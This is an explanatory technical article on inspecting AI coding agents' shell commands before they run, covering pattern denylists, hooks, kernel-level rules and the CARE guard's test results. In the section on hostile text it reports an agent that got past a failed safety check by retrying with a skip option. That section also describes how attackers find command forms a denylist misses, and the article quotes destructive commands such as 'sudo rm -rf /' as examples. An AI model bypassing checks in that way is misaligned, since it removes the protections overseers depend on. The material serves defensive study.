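# Inspecting scripts at execution time to block dangerous commands from AI coding agents

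## How a coding agent's command reaches the machine

Execution-time inspection means examining what a program is about to do, at or just before the moment it runs, and stopping it if the result would be harmful. It has become important for AI coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a real computer. They often work without a person watching each step, and much of what they run is code they wrote a few minutes earlier. A guard is a program that checks the agent's actions and can refuse them. If it reads only the command that starts this code, it gets very little information about what the code will do. For example, `bash cleanup.sh` names a script to run, but any harmful commands would be inside the file.

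### From the tool call to the disk

The model only produces text, and the software around it, the *agent harness*, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request to do something such as write a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. Codex's shell tool requires a command and accepts optional fields such as a working directory and a time limit. In Bolin's sample call, the command is `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The command text that the harness holds before anything runs is the *declared command*.

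Suppose that a developer asks an agent to free some disk space on a Linux machine. The agent makes three tool calls. The first writes a settings file, `settings.env`, which is supposed to record where the project keeps its build files (output that the developer can always generate again). The agent misspells the name of the variable:

```
BULID_DIR=/home/dana/project/build
```

The second tool call writes `cleanup.sh`, which loads the settings and deletes everything in the build folder:

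```
source ./settings.env
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

`rm` deletes files, `-rf` makes it delete folders and all their contents without asking, and the asterisk stands for every non-hidden name in the folder. The third tool call contains the declared command `bash cleanup.sh`.

Harnesses differ in what they do with that line before running it. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, advises them to run commands in a *sandbox* or check each command against strict lists of what to allow or deny. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files, network and privileges a process can use. Some harnesses also call a *hook*, a separate program that can refuse the tool call. A denylist, which names commands to refuse, won't block `bash cleanup.sh` unless it refuses all Bash scripts, and few developers could work with an agent under that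 rule.

The harness then passes the text to a shell, a program that reads command lines and starts other programs. Bash is a common one. According to *Shell Operation* in GNU's Bash Reference Manual, Bash reads its input, breaks it into words, parses the words into commands, performs expansions, sets up redirections of input and output, executes the command and, optionally, waits for it to finish. *Expansion* replaces variables, wildcards and nested commands with their values; the manual's *Shell Expansions* also lists arithmetic and a few other kinds. Because expansion happens after parsing and before execution, the command that runs can differ a good deal from the text as written.

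`bash cleanup.sh` contains nothing to expand, so Bash next looks up the word `bash`. According to GNU's *Command Search and Execution*, it looks first for a function of that name, then for a command built into the shell, and only then for a program file in a list of folders. Here it finds Bash's own program file. Like PowerShell and Python, Bash is an *interpreter*, a program that reads code and carries it out.

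A Unix process starts a program with the system call `execve`, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to *execve(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, the call takes three inputs: a program file, a list of argument strings and a list of environment settings. For the command `bash cleanup.sh`, the kernel receives the path of Bash and the arguments `bash` and `cleanup.sh`, but not the contents of the script. Starting the script by its own name doesn't change this, because the kernel takes the interpreter's name from the script's first line and starts that interpreter with the script's file name as an argument.

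The new Bash process opens `cleanup.sh` and goes through the same steps for each command in it. The first line sets `BULID_DIR`. The second line uses `BUILD_DIR`, which is not set, so Bash by default substitutes an empty string. `"$BUILD_DIR"/*` becomes `/*`, which Bash expands to the names of the folders at the top level of the disk, such as `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc` and `/home`. Bash calls `execve` again, this time for `rm`, with those names as its arguments. `rm` then requests the deletion of one file after another. If the agent runs under an ordinary user account, the kernel refuses to delete most system files, but `rm` continues to the developer's own files.

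Neither the script nor the settings file contains an instruction to delete anyone's home folder. The script supplies the program, the settings file should set the folder but doesn't, and the names of what gets deleted come from the disk. This is an *assembled operation*, meaning that its parts come from different files, variables or steps and are combined only when the script runs.

Agents have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when the user had given Codex full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary directory, and mistakenly deleted `$HOME` itself. Tom's Hardware reported another case in August 2026, in *Claude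 nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had asked Anthropic's model Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. While Claude was testing the script's safeguards, a reused variable name pointed the deletion at his home directory.

### The five inspection points

The route just described has five *inspection points*, places between the tool call and its effect where a guard can examine the command and block it.

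At the declared command, the harness has only one line of text to judge, but it also has the user's request, the working directory and the earlier tool calls. It handled both files when the agent wrote them, so a guard that keeps the history could in principle check the command together with the files' contents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a design, in which a language model acting as a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the standard setting on most plans in August 2026. File writes inside the project folder don't need the classifier's approval, but when a shell command follows, the classifier can read the earlier tool calls and judge what the agent put in the file. It has less information when the file was downloaded, written by another program or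 already in the project, because no tool call then contains the text.

The next place a guard can look is the *script body*, the code that the interpreter will run, whether it sits in a file, in the command itself or in input piped from another program. From the script body, a guard can identify which programs the script names and how the commands fit together, but often not the values they will use. In the example, a careful reader could find the fault by also opening `settings.env` and comparing the two spellings, because the value sits in a file. But a script can also take a folder name from the clock, a server or the output of another command, and then there is no value to read until the script is running.

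A guard inside the runtime, meaning the interpreter as it executes the script, can read the actual values of variables. When Bash reaches the second line, the guard can look up `BUILD_DIR`, find it empty, and still identify which line of which script is about to use it. But the guard covers only its own interpreter, so a check built into Bash can't inspect what happens inside a Python program that the script starts.

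The fourth point is the start of each program. Every `execve` call includes the program's path and its arguments after all expansion, whatever language the script was written in. But some actions don't start a program. According to GNU, when the first word of a simple command is the name of a builtin, the shell executes it directly, "without invoking another program". Similarly, a Python script can delete files through Python's own library. In both cases, a guard on program starts can inspect only the earlier start of the interpreter, not the action itself.

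In the last stage, the command acts on files and the network. The kernel handles every file removal and network connection, so a guard placed there works regardless of which program made the request or how the agent launched it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for this placement in *ActPlane*, a system that enforces rules for agents inside the Linux kernel. They give the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, which a guard on tool calls misses because it observes only requests that pass through the harness. They also acknowledge that existing kernel-level controls govern access to resources without taking the task into account, and that these controls refuse requests with only an error code such as EPERM ("operation not permitted"), which leaves the agent to guess what it did wrong.

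Applied to `cleanup.sh`, the five points give a guard the following:

| Inspection point | What a guard sees | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Declared command | `bash cleanup.sh` | The contents of the file |
| Script body | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, and the line that loads the settings | The value of `BUILD_DIR` |
| Code inside the runtime | The same line, with `BUILD_DIR` empty | What `rm` does once it runs |
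| Arguments of each program started | `rm` with `-rf`, `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on | The script line and the variable behind those names |
| Effects on files and network | Requests to remove individual files | The reason for the requests |

As a command moves down toward the machine, a guard can see less of its context but more of what it will actually do. The empty variable first becomes visible inside the runtime, and the list of top-level folders is clear when `rm` starts. Both happen before any file is deleted. At the last point, a guard must decide on each request separately, so it needs to know in advance which folders are off limits. If it waits for a suspicious number of deletions, it will already have allowed some.

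Some accidents are visible much earlier, in the command the agent declares. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs and so has an interest in such stories, describes a case where Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` during routine maintenance. The shell expands `~` to the user's home folder, so the stray `~/` erased a developer's documents, photographs and saved passwords. The whole error was in that one line, so a simple check of it could have prevented the deletion.

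### Honest mistakes and hostile text

In all these accidents, the agent was trying to do what the user wanted and got it wrong. A different danger is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, treats accidents and prompt injection as separate safety problems and worries more about prompt injection.

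Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: honest mistakes, prompt injection, overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, and a misaligned model, which pursues its own goal. For the design of a guard, overeager behaviour mostly belongs with mistakes, and a misaligned model belongs with injection because in both cases something is working against the user. Anthropic says the defence in all four cases is to block the action. Blocking it prevents the harm whatever the cause, but the same guard may not recognise the action equally often in each case.

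A mistaken agent writes its commands in the ordinary way, because it has no reason to do otherwise. If there are a hundred equally common ways to write a certain destructive command and a guard recognises ninety-nine, its *detection rate* against accidents, the share of dangerous commands it stops, will be about 99 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to how well the guard will stop someone who writes instructions for the agent with the guard in mind, because this person needs only the one form it misses and can keep trying until they find it. An attacker may also want to copy a password and send it away rather than destroy files. This leaves every file in place, so a guard designed for accidents like the `cleanup.sh` one does not check for it.

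An agent may also be able to write to the guard's own settings. It is unlikely to disable them by accident, but it may do so on instruction. Zheng and colleagues build ActPlane's threat model around this difference. A privileged process loads the most important rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change them, so they should hold even if an adversary controls the agent completely. Agents can also write further rules for themselves while they work. Zheng and colleagues claim only that these rules help a "cooperative-but-fallible" agent, since an adversary in control of the agent could weaken them.

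The two threats can overlap. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check, and which then retried with an option that skips the check. Nobody had planted instructions, and the agent was only trying to finish the job, but it acted as one would expect an attacker to. A guard designed on the assumption that honest agents accept a refusal would have failed in this case.

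### The report of 48,218 deleted files

The most widely reported accident of this kind dates from September 2026. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered the claim on 25 September, and by then the post was gone. The press accounts rely on that post and the logs published with it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The account below is detailed and technically plausible, but it comes from one person.

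The developer had asked the agent to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical options prices, and the first ten went well. The eleventh involved replacing an old test copy of the project with a fresh one, without touching the live files. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, the old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*, which are Windows folders that point to other folders on the same computer. TechRadar's *I broke something* adds that these pointed back to the live working files. The deletion followed the junctions and removed 55,550 files in all, of which the developer had wanted to delete only the 7,332. It also removed the folders where Git, the version-control program, kept the project's history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore their contents.

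A script caused the loss, rather than a direct deletion command. Centrum.cz describes a Python script that the agent had written to remove the old test copy, and *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, also attributes the loss to a cleanup script that the agent had generated. The script was supposed not to follow symbolic links, but this precaution did not apply to a Windows junction, which is a different kind of pointer.

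This makes the case harder than `cleanup.sh`. A guard that read the script body would have found a deletion aimed at a folder the user wanted gone, with a sensible-looking safeguard around it. As far as the account shows, no variable was empty and nothing was misspelled. The fault came from how the code interacted with the 614 junctions on the disk, which a guard reading only the code could not have known about. An operating-system rule that made the live project read-only for the agent would have applied whichever path the script took to reach it. Watching the agent would have been a poor substitute because, by the developer's figures, the script deleted about 540 files a second, so someone who noticed after ten seconds would have been too late to save about 5,400 files.

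## Matching the declared command against patterns

The simplest guard works at the first inspection point and compares the declared command with a list of patterns. A *pattern rule* fires when the command matches a fixed string, a wildcard or a regular expression (a notation that describes a set of strings). Developers can set up such rules in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI (GitHub's coding agent for the terminal).

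### Denylist, allowlist and everything else

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) describe the usual arrangement. The harness first compares the command with the denylist and refuses it if any rule matches. It then checks the *allowlist*, which names commands that may run without further review. It sends everything else to a person or a language model for approval. Chen and Lin think the denylist provides most of the protection, because people soon approve nearly every request.

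According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. The deny rule `Bash(git push *)` blocks commands that begin with `git push`, with the asterisk standing for any text. Because deny rules come first, a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a developer denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for one harmless listing command has no effect.

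Codex compares whole words in commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule specifies the first words of the commands it matches, such as `gh`, `pr` and `view`, and a decision of `forbidden`, `prompt` or `allow`. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision.

A missed match is more dangerous on the denylist than on the allowlist. If an allow rule misses a harmless command, the user has to answer an unnecessary question, but if a deny rule misses a dangerous one, the command goes on to the later checks and may run. Allow rules can also match too much. Some tools run whatever command follows their name, so an allow rule with a wildcard after the tool's name approves any command passed to that tool. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command.

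### A hook from input to verdict

A hook lets an organisation write its own check. GitHub's *Using hooks with Copilot CLI for predictable, policy-compliant execution* goes through a complete example, in which a configuration file in the project tells Copilot to run a short script before every tool call. When the agent wants to run `bash cleanup.sh`, Copilot starts the script and passes it a description of the call in JSON, a text format for structured data. Without the session identifier and the time, the input looks like this:

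```
{
  "cwd": "/home/dana/project",
  "toolName": "bash",
  "toolArgs": "{\"command\":\"bash cleanup.sh\"}"
}
```

`cwd` is the working directory. The input doesn't include the user's request, the earlier tool calls or the text of `cleanup.sh`.

The script first checks the tool's name and applies its rules only to `bash` calls, so it has already let through the calls that wrote `settings.env` and `cleanup.sh`. It then extracts the command and tests it against regular expressions for four kinds of danger: gaining administrator rights, deleting everything under the root directory, low-level disk operations, and running a script straight from a download. `bash cleanup.sh` matches none of them, so the script ends without output and Copilot continues with its normal permission process.

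GitHub also supplies a test command that the script should refuse, `sudo rm -rf /`, which would delete the whole disk with administrator rights. For this input the script prints a verdict:

```
{"permissionDecision":"deny",
 "permissionDecisionReason":"Privilege escalation requires manual approval."}
```

Copilot then doesn't run the command. The command breaks two rules, but the script stops at the first match, so the reason it returns covers only the administrator rights. If an agent responded by trying again without `sudo`, the rule on deletion would block the command.

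A hook can also return "ask", which puts the question to the user. GitHub's cloud agent runs with no user present and treats "ask" as a refusal.

The harness also needs a policy for a hook that breaks. When a guard can't decide whether to allow a command, it *fails closed* if the command is refused and *fails open* if the command may go ahead. Copilot does both, depending on the failure. If a hook script crashes, Copilot refuses the tool call, even if the script had already printed an approval. If the script exceeds its time limit (30 seconds by default), Copilot prints a warning and continues with the normal permission process. When the hook is a web service, any network error has the same result as a timeout.

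A Bash script in GitHub's tutorial appears to fail closed by accident. It includes a temporary rule that refuses a harmless test command, but the rule calls the function `deny` before the script defines it. The script should therefore crash, and Copilot should refuse the command because of the crash, without the rule's message. A developer who checked only that Copilot had refused the command would conclude that the rule worked.

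A denylist's protection also depends on when the harness calls the hook. Docker's *Hooks* describes a `pre_tool_use` hook in Docker Agent, the company's software for running agents. By default, this hook does not run for tool calls that the user's settings approve automatically, so a denylist placed there would miss the commands that no person reviews. Docker provides a separate stage, `tool_guard`, which runs before any approval and blocks the call if the guard fails.

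In GitHub's tutorial, the hook's files are inside the project, where an agent with write access could change them. For organisations that need stronger protection, GitHub offers machine-wide policy hooks that only an administrator can install or modify. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a matching deny rule still blocks a command that a hook has approved.

### Prempti's rules

Prempti moves the decision from the hook to a separate program. It is an experimental project from the team behind Falco, an open-source monitor for servers and containers. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco, Prempti's hook sends a description of each tool call to Falco's rule engine on the same machine. The engine compares the call with its rules and returns allow, deny or ask. Each rule includes a message to the agent explaining why Prempti stopped the call.

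The rules cover file tools as well as shell commands. By default, Prempti refuses reads and writes in folders that hold passwords and access keys, and it can ask the user before the agent touches a file outside the project. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* describes coverage as strongest for structured tools such as these. A rule can check the path directly in a file-write request because the path has its own field, whereas in a shell command the path is part of a line of text that the shell has not yet interpreted.

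The published sample rule refuses commands that pipe one program's output into Bash or a similar shell, which runs it as code. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* gives a version that searches the command for three strings, one for each of three shells. CNCF's version searches for seven, mostly because the space after the pipe symbol is optional. Both versions include the string `| sh`, which is also the beginning of `| sha256sum`. Read literally, the rule would refuse `cat release.zip | sha256sum`, a harmless command that computes a checksum, used to verify that a download is intact.

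Grasso acknowledges that Prempti is limited to evaluating tool calls as the agent declares them. If the agent compiles a program and then runs it, Prempti receives the compile command and the program's name, but no information about what the program does.

### The vendors' own warnings

Anthropic and OpenAI both document how easily a pattern can fail to match. One of OpenAI's examples is a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change to a project. The rule doesn't match if there is an option between `pr` and `view`, even though the command still displays the same thing. Codex's rules, which OpenAI labels experimental, control which commands may run outside the sandbox. The operating system still restricts commands that run inside it.

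Anthropic calls Bash patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to limit `curl`, a download program, to GitHub addresses. The rule doesn't match ordinary download commands that put an option before the address, use `https` instead of `http`, or store the address in a variable.

Anthropic says that a deny rule stops the form of a command that Claude usually writes, but "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule that denies access to a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to common commands that it recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for protection that doesn't depend on the command text.

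### Why text can't settle the effect

Better patterns can fix some of these failures but not all of them. Chen and Lin provide definitions that make the reason precise. They treat a deny rule as a function of a program name *c* and its list of arguments *a*:

```
r(c, a) = true or false
```

An operation is a function on the possible states *S* of some part of the machine, such as its file system:

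```
o : S → S
```

A command performs the operation if running it changes the state from *s* to *o(s)*. Deleting Dana's home folder, for example, turns a disk that has the folder into one that doesn't. The harm is this change to the disk, but the rule's only input is text.

Many different commands can have the same effect, because a Unix system has many programs that can delete, copy or print a file. Chen and Lin say that a denylist *fully blocks* an operation only if it blocks every command on the machine that performs it. To test real denylists, they built ShellSieve, in which a language model proposes commands and the system runs each one in a sandbox to check its effect on files. Among 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent, depending on the file operation, did not fully block the operation they were meant to block.

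Chen and Lin count a list as failing if even one alternative remains, however rarely anyone would use it, so their failure rate is not the share of dangerous commands that get through. That standard is right for the threat they study, an attacker who knows the list, but it is little help in estimating how often a list would stop an honest mistake. They also had to infer what each author wanted to block from the commands the author did block. On the other hand, the language model can't have found every alternative, so the true failure rates may be higher.

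On Chen and Lin's test machine, a denylist that already refused some ways of printing a file needed 217 more commands on average to refuse them all. Many programs on such a list would also have ordinary uses, so refusing them outright would stop the agent from doing its work.

A longer list also can't help when the same command can have different effects. If `settings.env` spells `BUILD_DIR` correctly, `bash cleanup.sh` deletes the old build files, as the developer asked. If the name is misspelled, the script goes on to delete the home folder. The difference is in a file on disk and the declared command is identical, so any rule that reads only the command must give the same answer in both cases. It either blocks a harmless cleanup or allows the accident.

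A guard can therefore make two errors. It can miss a dangerous operation, or it can raise a false alarm. The share of harmless commands that it wrongly stops is its *false-positive rate*. A rule that refuses every command containing `rm -rf` makes both errors:

| Declared command | Contains `rm -rf` | Change on the disk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf /home/dana` | Yes | Loss of the home folder | Correct refusal |
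| `bash cleanup.sh`, with the misspelled setting | No | Loss of the home folder | Missed operation |
| `grep "rm -rf" cleanup.sh` | Yes | None | False alarm |
| `ls` | No | None | Correct approval |

`grep` prints the lines of a file that contain the given words. A careful agent might well run this command to check a script for dangerous deletions, and the rule would block it. GitHub's sample hook has a similar problem. Its rule against formatting a disk matches the word `format` anywhere in a command, so it would also block `npm run format`, which in many projects tidies the layout of the source code.

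The guard checks the declared command before the shell expands it, so it can miss a dangerous operation even when that operation is in the command itself. If the agent had skipped the script and declared `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` directly, a rule against deleting `/` would not have matched, because the path starts with a variable name instead of a slash. The shell would still have passed `rm` the list of top-level folders. A stricter rule could refuse every deletion that contains a variable, but it would probably block mostly routine cleanups in which the variable had the right value.

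Apache Magpie, an open-source framework for agents that help maintain software projects, has a guard called *agent-guard* that parses commands in considerable detail before applying its rules. However, its documentation says the guard cannot catch a script that one command writes and a later command runs, because it examines one command at a time.

### What patterns do well

Pattern rules are fast. Apache Magpie's guard takes a few milliseconds for any command that its rules don't cover, so a developer can run it before every shell command without noticing a delay. The guard doesn't need a language model, and most of its rules work without a network connection.

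They are also predictable. Developers often put their rules in the model's starting instructions, but Magpie argues that this isn't enough when breaking a rule would have serious consequences. After forty tool calls, the model may no longer follow the instruction, or it may have read a bug report that persuades it to do something else. A hook applies the same rule to the fortieth command as to the first, and the bug report can't change that rule. The hook gives the same verdict whether a command came from an honest mistake or a planted instruction, though an attacker can still try to find a command that no rule matches. Magpie also advises users to install the guard outside the folders that the agent can write to.

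People can check the rules before relying on them. In OpenAI's Codex, a rule's author can list commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests these examples when it loads the rule. A separate command shows which rules would apply to a given command line. Prempti has a monitor mode, which records what the rules would have done but blocks nothing. GitHub likewise recommends starting with logs alone and adding refusals once a team knows which commands its agents normally run. Logging first helps a team find false alarms, such as one on `npm run format`, before they interrupt anyone. When a rule refuses a command, the developer can read the rule to see why, which is harder when a language model makes the decision.

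The rules are most reliable when the text of a command nearly determines its effect. For example, one of Apache Magpie's rules blocks a `git commit` whose message credits the AI agent as a co-author, unless the project's maintainers want such credits. The commit would record that message in the project's history as written. The refusal message includes instructions for correcting the command, so the agent can continue.

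Some destructive mistakes come close to this, such as the stray `~/` in the accident Docker described. A rule that blocks recursive deletion when the home folder is among the targets would have stopped that command, and few developers would need an exception. GitHub's sample hook protects only the root of the disk, so a team that copies it would have to add this rule.

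## Parsing and normalising a command before it runs

A pattern rule treats a command as a string of characters, so it can't distinguish a program's name from the same letters inside quoted text. A guard can avoid many of these mistakes by parsing the command first, as the shell does, and then judging its parts. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a guard of this kind. CARE checks one Bash command at a time, just before the shell receives it. It has the paths of the project folder and the user's home folder and can resolve symbolic links, but it has no access to the user's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning.

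### From text to a syntax tree

CARE begins by rewriting the command in a standard form, a step called *normalisation*. It helps because the same operation can come in different wrappings. For example, a command may start a second shell and give it the real command as a quoted string:

```
sh -c "rm -rf build"
```

CARE removes the wrapper and continues with `rm -rf build`. It also simplifies quotation marks and escape characters, decodes some kinds of encoded text, and fills in variables that the command itself sets. It keeps the original text so later checks can examine both versions.

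CARE's normalisation is *bounded*, meaning it applies a fixed series of rewrites once, starts no other program, and doesn't try to work out everything the command could mean. Some commands contain other commands whose output becomes part of the text. The only sure way to know that output is to run them, which a guard can't safely do before reaching a verdict. Values from outside the command also remain unknown, so CARE could recognise `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` as a forced deletion but couldn't tell which folder it targets.

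CARE then parses the rewritten command with *bashlex*, a Python version of Bash's own parser that executes nothing. The result is a *syntax tree*, a structure that separates programs, arguments, quoted data and nested commands. Here is a simplified tree for `grep "rm -rf" cleanup.sh | wc -l`, which counts the lines of a script that contain a forced deletion:

```
pipeline
  command
    program:   grep
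    argument:  rm -rf
    argument:  cleanup.sh
  command
    program:   wc
    argument:  -l
```

The tree shows that `rm -rf` is text for `grep` to search for, and that nothing here deletes a file. The tree for `cat release.zip | sha256sum` would show `sha256sum` as the program after the pipe, so a guard wouldn't confuse it with the shell `sh`. Nested commands have their own branches, so a guard can check each one separately.

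The parser, *bashlex*, doesn't support arithmetic expressions and treats some complicated variable expansions as plain text. In a side test, it failed to parse 11 per cent of 65 dangerous Bash commands. When parsing fails, CARE fails closed if the command contains a high-risk word, and continues with its remaining checks if it doesn't. Parsing gaps matter because an attacker can exploit any difference between how the guard and the shell read a command. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw of this type in the check for read-only commands in Claude Code versions before 1.0.93.

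### Four scores and two thresholds

CARE next gives the command four scores between 0 and 1.

The *semantic score* depends mainly on the program. CARE lists about 250 program names in nine risk classes. Programs that only read, such as `ls`, score 0. Copying files locally scores 0.15, transferring them over a network 0.40, starting another interpreter 0.60, and formatting a disk 1.00. Unlisted programs score 0.35. Risky options can raise the score, up to 1.

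The *path score* depends on which files the command names and whether it reads or writes them. Reading a system file such as `/etc/os-release` scores 0.10, but writing to `/etc/profile`, which contains commands that run when users log in, scores 0.70. Reading or writing private keys or saved passwords scores at least 0.85. The project folder and the folders for temporary files score 0. If a command names several paths, CARE uses the highest score.

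The *pattern score* comes from 139 rules. CARE multiplies each matching rule's confidence by a weight for its source and takes the highest result. Rules from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, have a weight of 1.00. Rules from GTFOBins, a list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse, have a weight of 0.85. Rules that Liu and colleagues wrote have a weight of 0.60.

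The *structure score* comes from the syntax tree. An ordinary pipe between two programs scores 0.05, while a pipe into an interpreter scores 1.00.

CARE adds the four scores with fixed weights:

```
score = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

It allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and refuses it if the total is 0.35 or more. Anything in between is unclear. The total is a rule of thumb and not a probability, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean a 30 per cent chance of harm. Liu and colleagues print the calculation for three commands:

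| Command | Semantic | Path | Pattern | Structure | Total | First verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the shell start another program when it exits | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | Unclear |
| Copies a build folder to another machine | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.345 | Unclear |
| Deletes system logs, in disguised form | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.975 | Refuse |

For the first command, only the semantic score is above zero, so the weighted score is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. The second command is an ordinary way to deploy software, but it falls just short of the refusal threshold.

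No single score can bring the total to 0.35. Even a semantic score of 1.00 contributes only 0.30, so a clearly destructive command could fall in the unclear range if the other checks found nothing. CARE therefore refuses an unclear command when there is a confident match with a rule from one of the public catalogues, a semantic score of at least 0.70 in a high-risk class, a write to a protected path, or any access to passwords or keys.

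If none of these applies, CARE refers the command to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The model receives the command, the total score, and the names of the checks and rules that raised it, and it answers SAFE or DANGEROUS. It is instructed to answer DANGEROUS when in doubt. Of the two unclear commands in the table, the model correctly refused the first and correctly allowed the second.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version without the model, called static CARE here, which refuses every unclear command. Adding the model can therefore allow commands that static CARE would refuse, but it can't add refusals.

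### The test on 549 commands

The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of simulated attacks, and RedCode-Exec, a set of attack tests for coding agents. Most of the harmless ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of commands paired with English descriptions. Liu and colleagues chose CARE's weights and thresholds using 1,313 other commands, and they did not split variants of the same command between the tuning and test sets.

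They summarise each guard's performance with a measure called *F1*, which combines the detection rate with *precision*, the share of refusals that are correct:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)
```

CARE with the model refused 167 of the dangerous commands and three harmless ones, a detection rate of 75.91 per cent and a precision of 98.2 per cent. Its F1 score, which is high only if both of these are high, was 85.64.

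The same test covered several other guards. One was a list of 22 pattern rules, and another was OpenClaw4Layer, a rule-based guard that Liu and colleagues rebuilt from a published design. A third queried Qwen3-Coder-30B about every command, and a fourth was Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from IBM.

| Guard | Detection rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | F1 | Mean time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
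| 22 pattern rules | 17.27 | 0.00 | 29.46 | 0.01 |
| OpenClaw4Layer | 57.27 | 0.30 | 72.62 | 0.02 |
| Model asked about every command | 67.27 | 11.25 | 73.09 | 45.90 |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27 | 45.90 | 65.58 | 17.25 |
| Static CARE | 75.91 | 1.82 | 84.99 | 0.34 |
| CARE with the model | 75.91 | 0.91 | 85.64 | 2.32 |

The model reviewed 23 commands and released three, all harmless file transfers between machines. With so few cases, the difference between the two versions of CARE isn't statistically significant.

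The pattern rules did poorly partly because of which dangerous commands were in the test. The 22 rules mainly target destruction and data theft, and they caught 13 of the 26 destructive commands but only one of the 80 that reached outside the project folder. CARE caught 23 and 50 respectively. The destructive commands are the most relevant to accidental deletion, and the gap is smaller there, but they came from attack tests, not from agents' mistakes.

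The test may also favour CARE, because Atomic Red Team labels each of its attacks with a MITRE ATT&CK technique, and 92 of CARE's 139 rules come from the same catalogue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sources may overlap, which is one reason they also tested CARE on other collections.

Both versions are fast enough to run before every command. The version with the model has a median delay of 0.24 ms because most commands never reach the model, but the slowest one per cent take about 50 ms or longer. These times come from a server with four H100 GPUs that ran the model locally. A developer who sent unclear commands to a remote model would probably wait longer.

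### Which parts do the work

Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of static CARE contributes by removing one at a time and repeating the test. F1 fell from 84.99 to 58.31 without the semantic score, to 68.04 without the path score, and to 75.49 without the pattern score. Removing the syntax tree and the structure score lowered it only to 83.20. Most of CARE's advantage in this test therefore came from information about what programs do and which paths are sensitive, and much less came from the tree. Liu and colleagues still consider the tree important for splitting pipelines and nested commands correctly.

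Without the pattern rules, static CARE wrongly refused one harmless command instead of six, but it caught only 134 dangerous commands instead of 167.

The results also depend heavily on the lower threshold. When Liu and colleagues reduced it from 0.15 to 0.10, the detection rate rose to 96.82 per cent, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.82 to 23.10 per cent. The formula suggests why. A program that isn't on CARE's list has a semantic score of 0.35, which adds 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the total. If nothing else looks suspicious, CARE allows the program at a threshold of 0.15, but static CARE refuses it at 0.10. A team could probably reduce false alarms by adding its own tools to the list before lowering the threshold, but the study didn't test this.

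### Where plain patterns won

CARE with the model scored lower than the 22 pattern rules on commands from Exploit-DB, a public archive of code that demonstrates security flaws, with an F1 of 66.33 against 81.52. The test had 123 dangerous commands and 123 harmless ones. These scores imply that the pattern rules caught 86 of the dangerous commands and wrongly refused two harmless ones, while CARE caught 66 and wrongly refused ten.

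Liu and colleagues attribute this to the formulaic style of exploit code, which contains many familiar destructive phrases that a keyword rule can match without context. One of their examples is the forced deletion of a single file in the temporary folder. CARE gives that folder a path score of 0, which is sensible because deleting a temporary file is usually harmless. Some of the commands CARE missed may therefore have been dangerous only as part of the exploit they appeared in.

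On the other collections, CARE did better than the pattern rules. It detected 90.8 per cent of 250 disguised commands, compared with 39.2 per cent for the rules, which suggests that normalisation helps against an adversary. On 69 commands from GTFOBins, its F1 was 68.91, compared with 51.61 for the rules. Asking the model about every command gave a higher F1 of 83.56, with a false-positive rate of 23.19 per cent.

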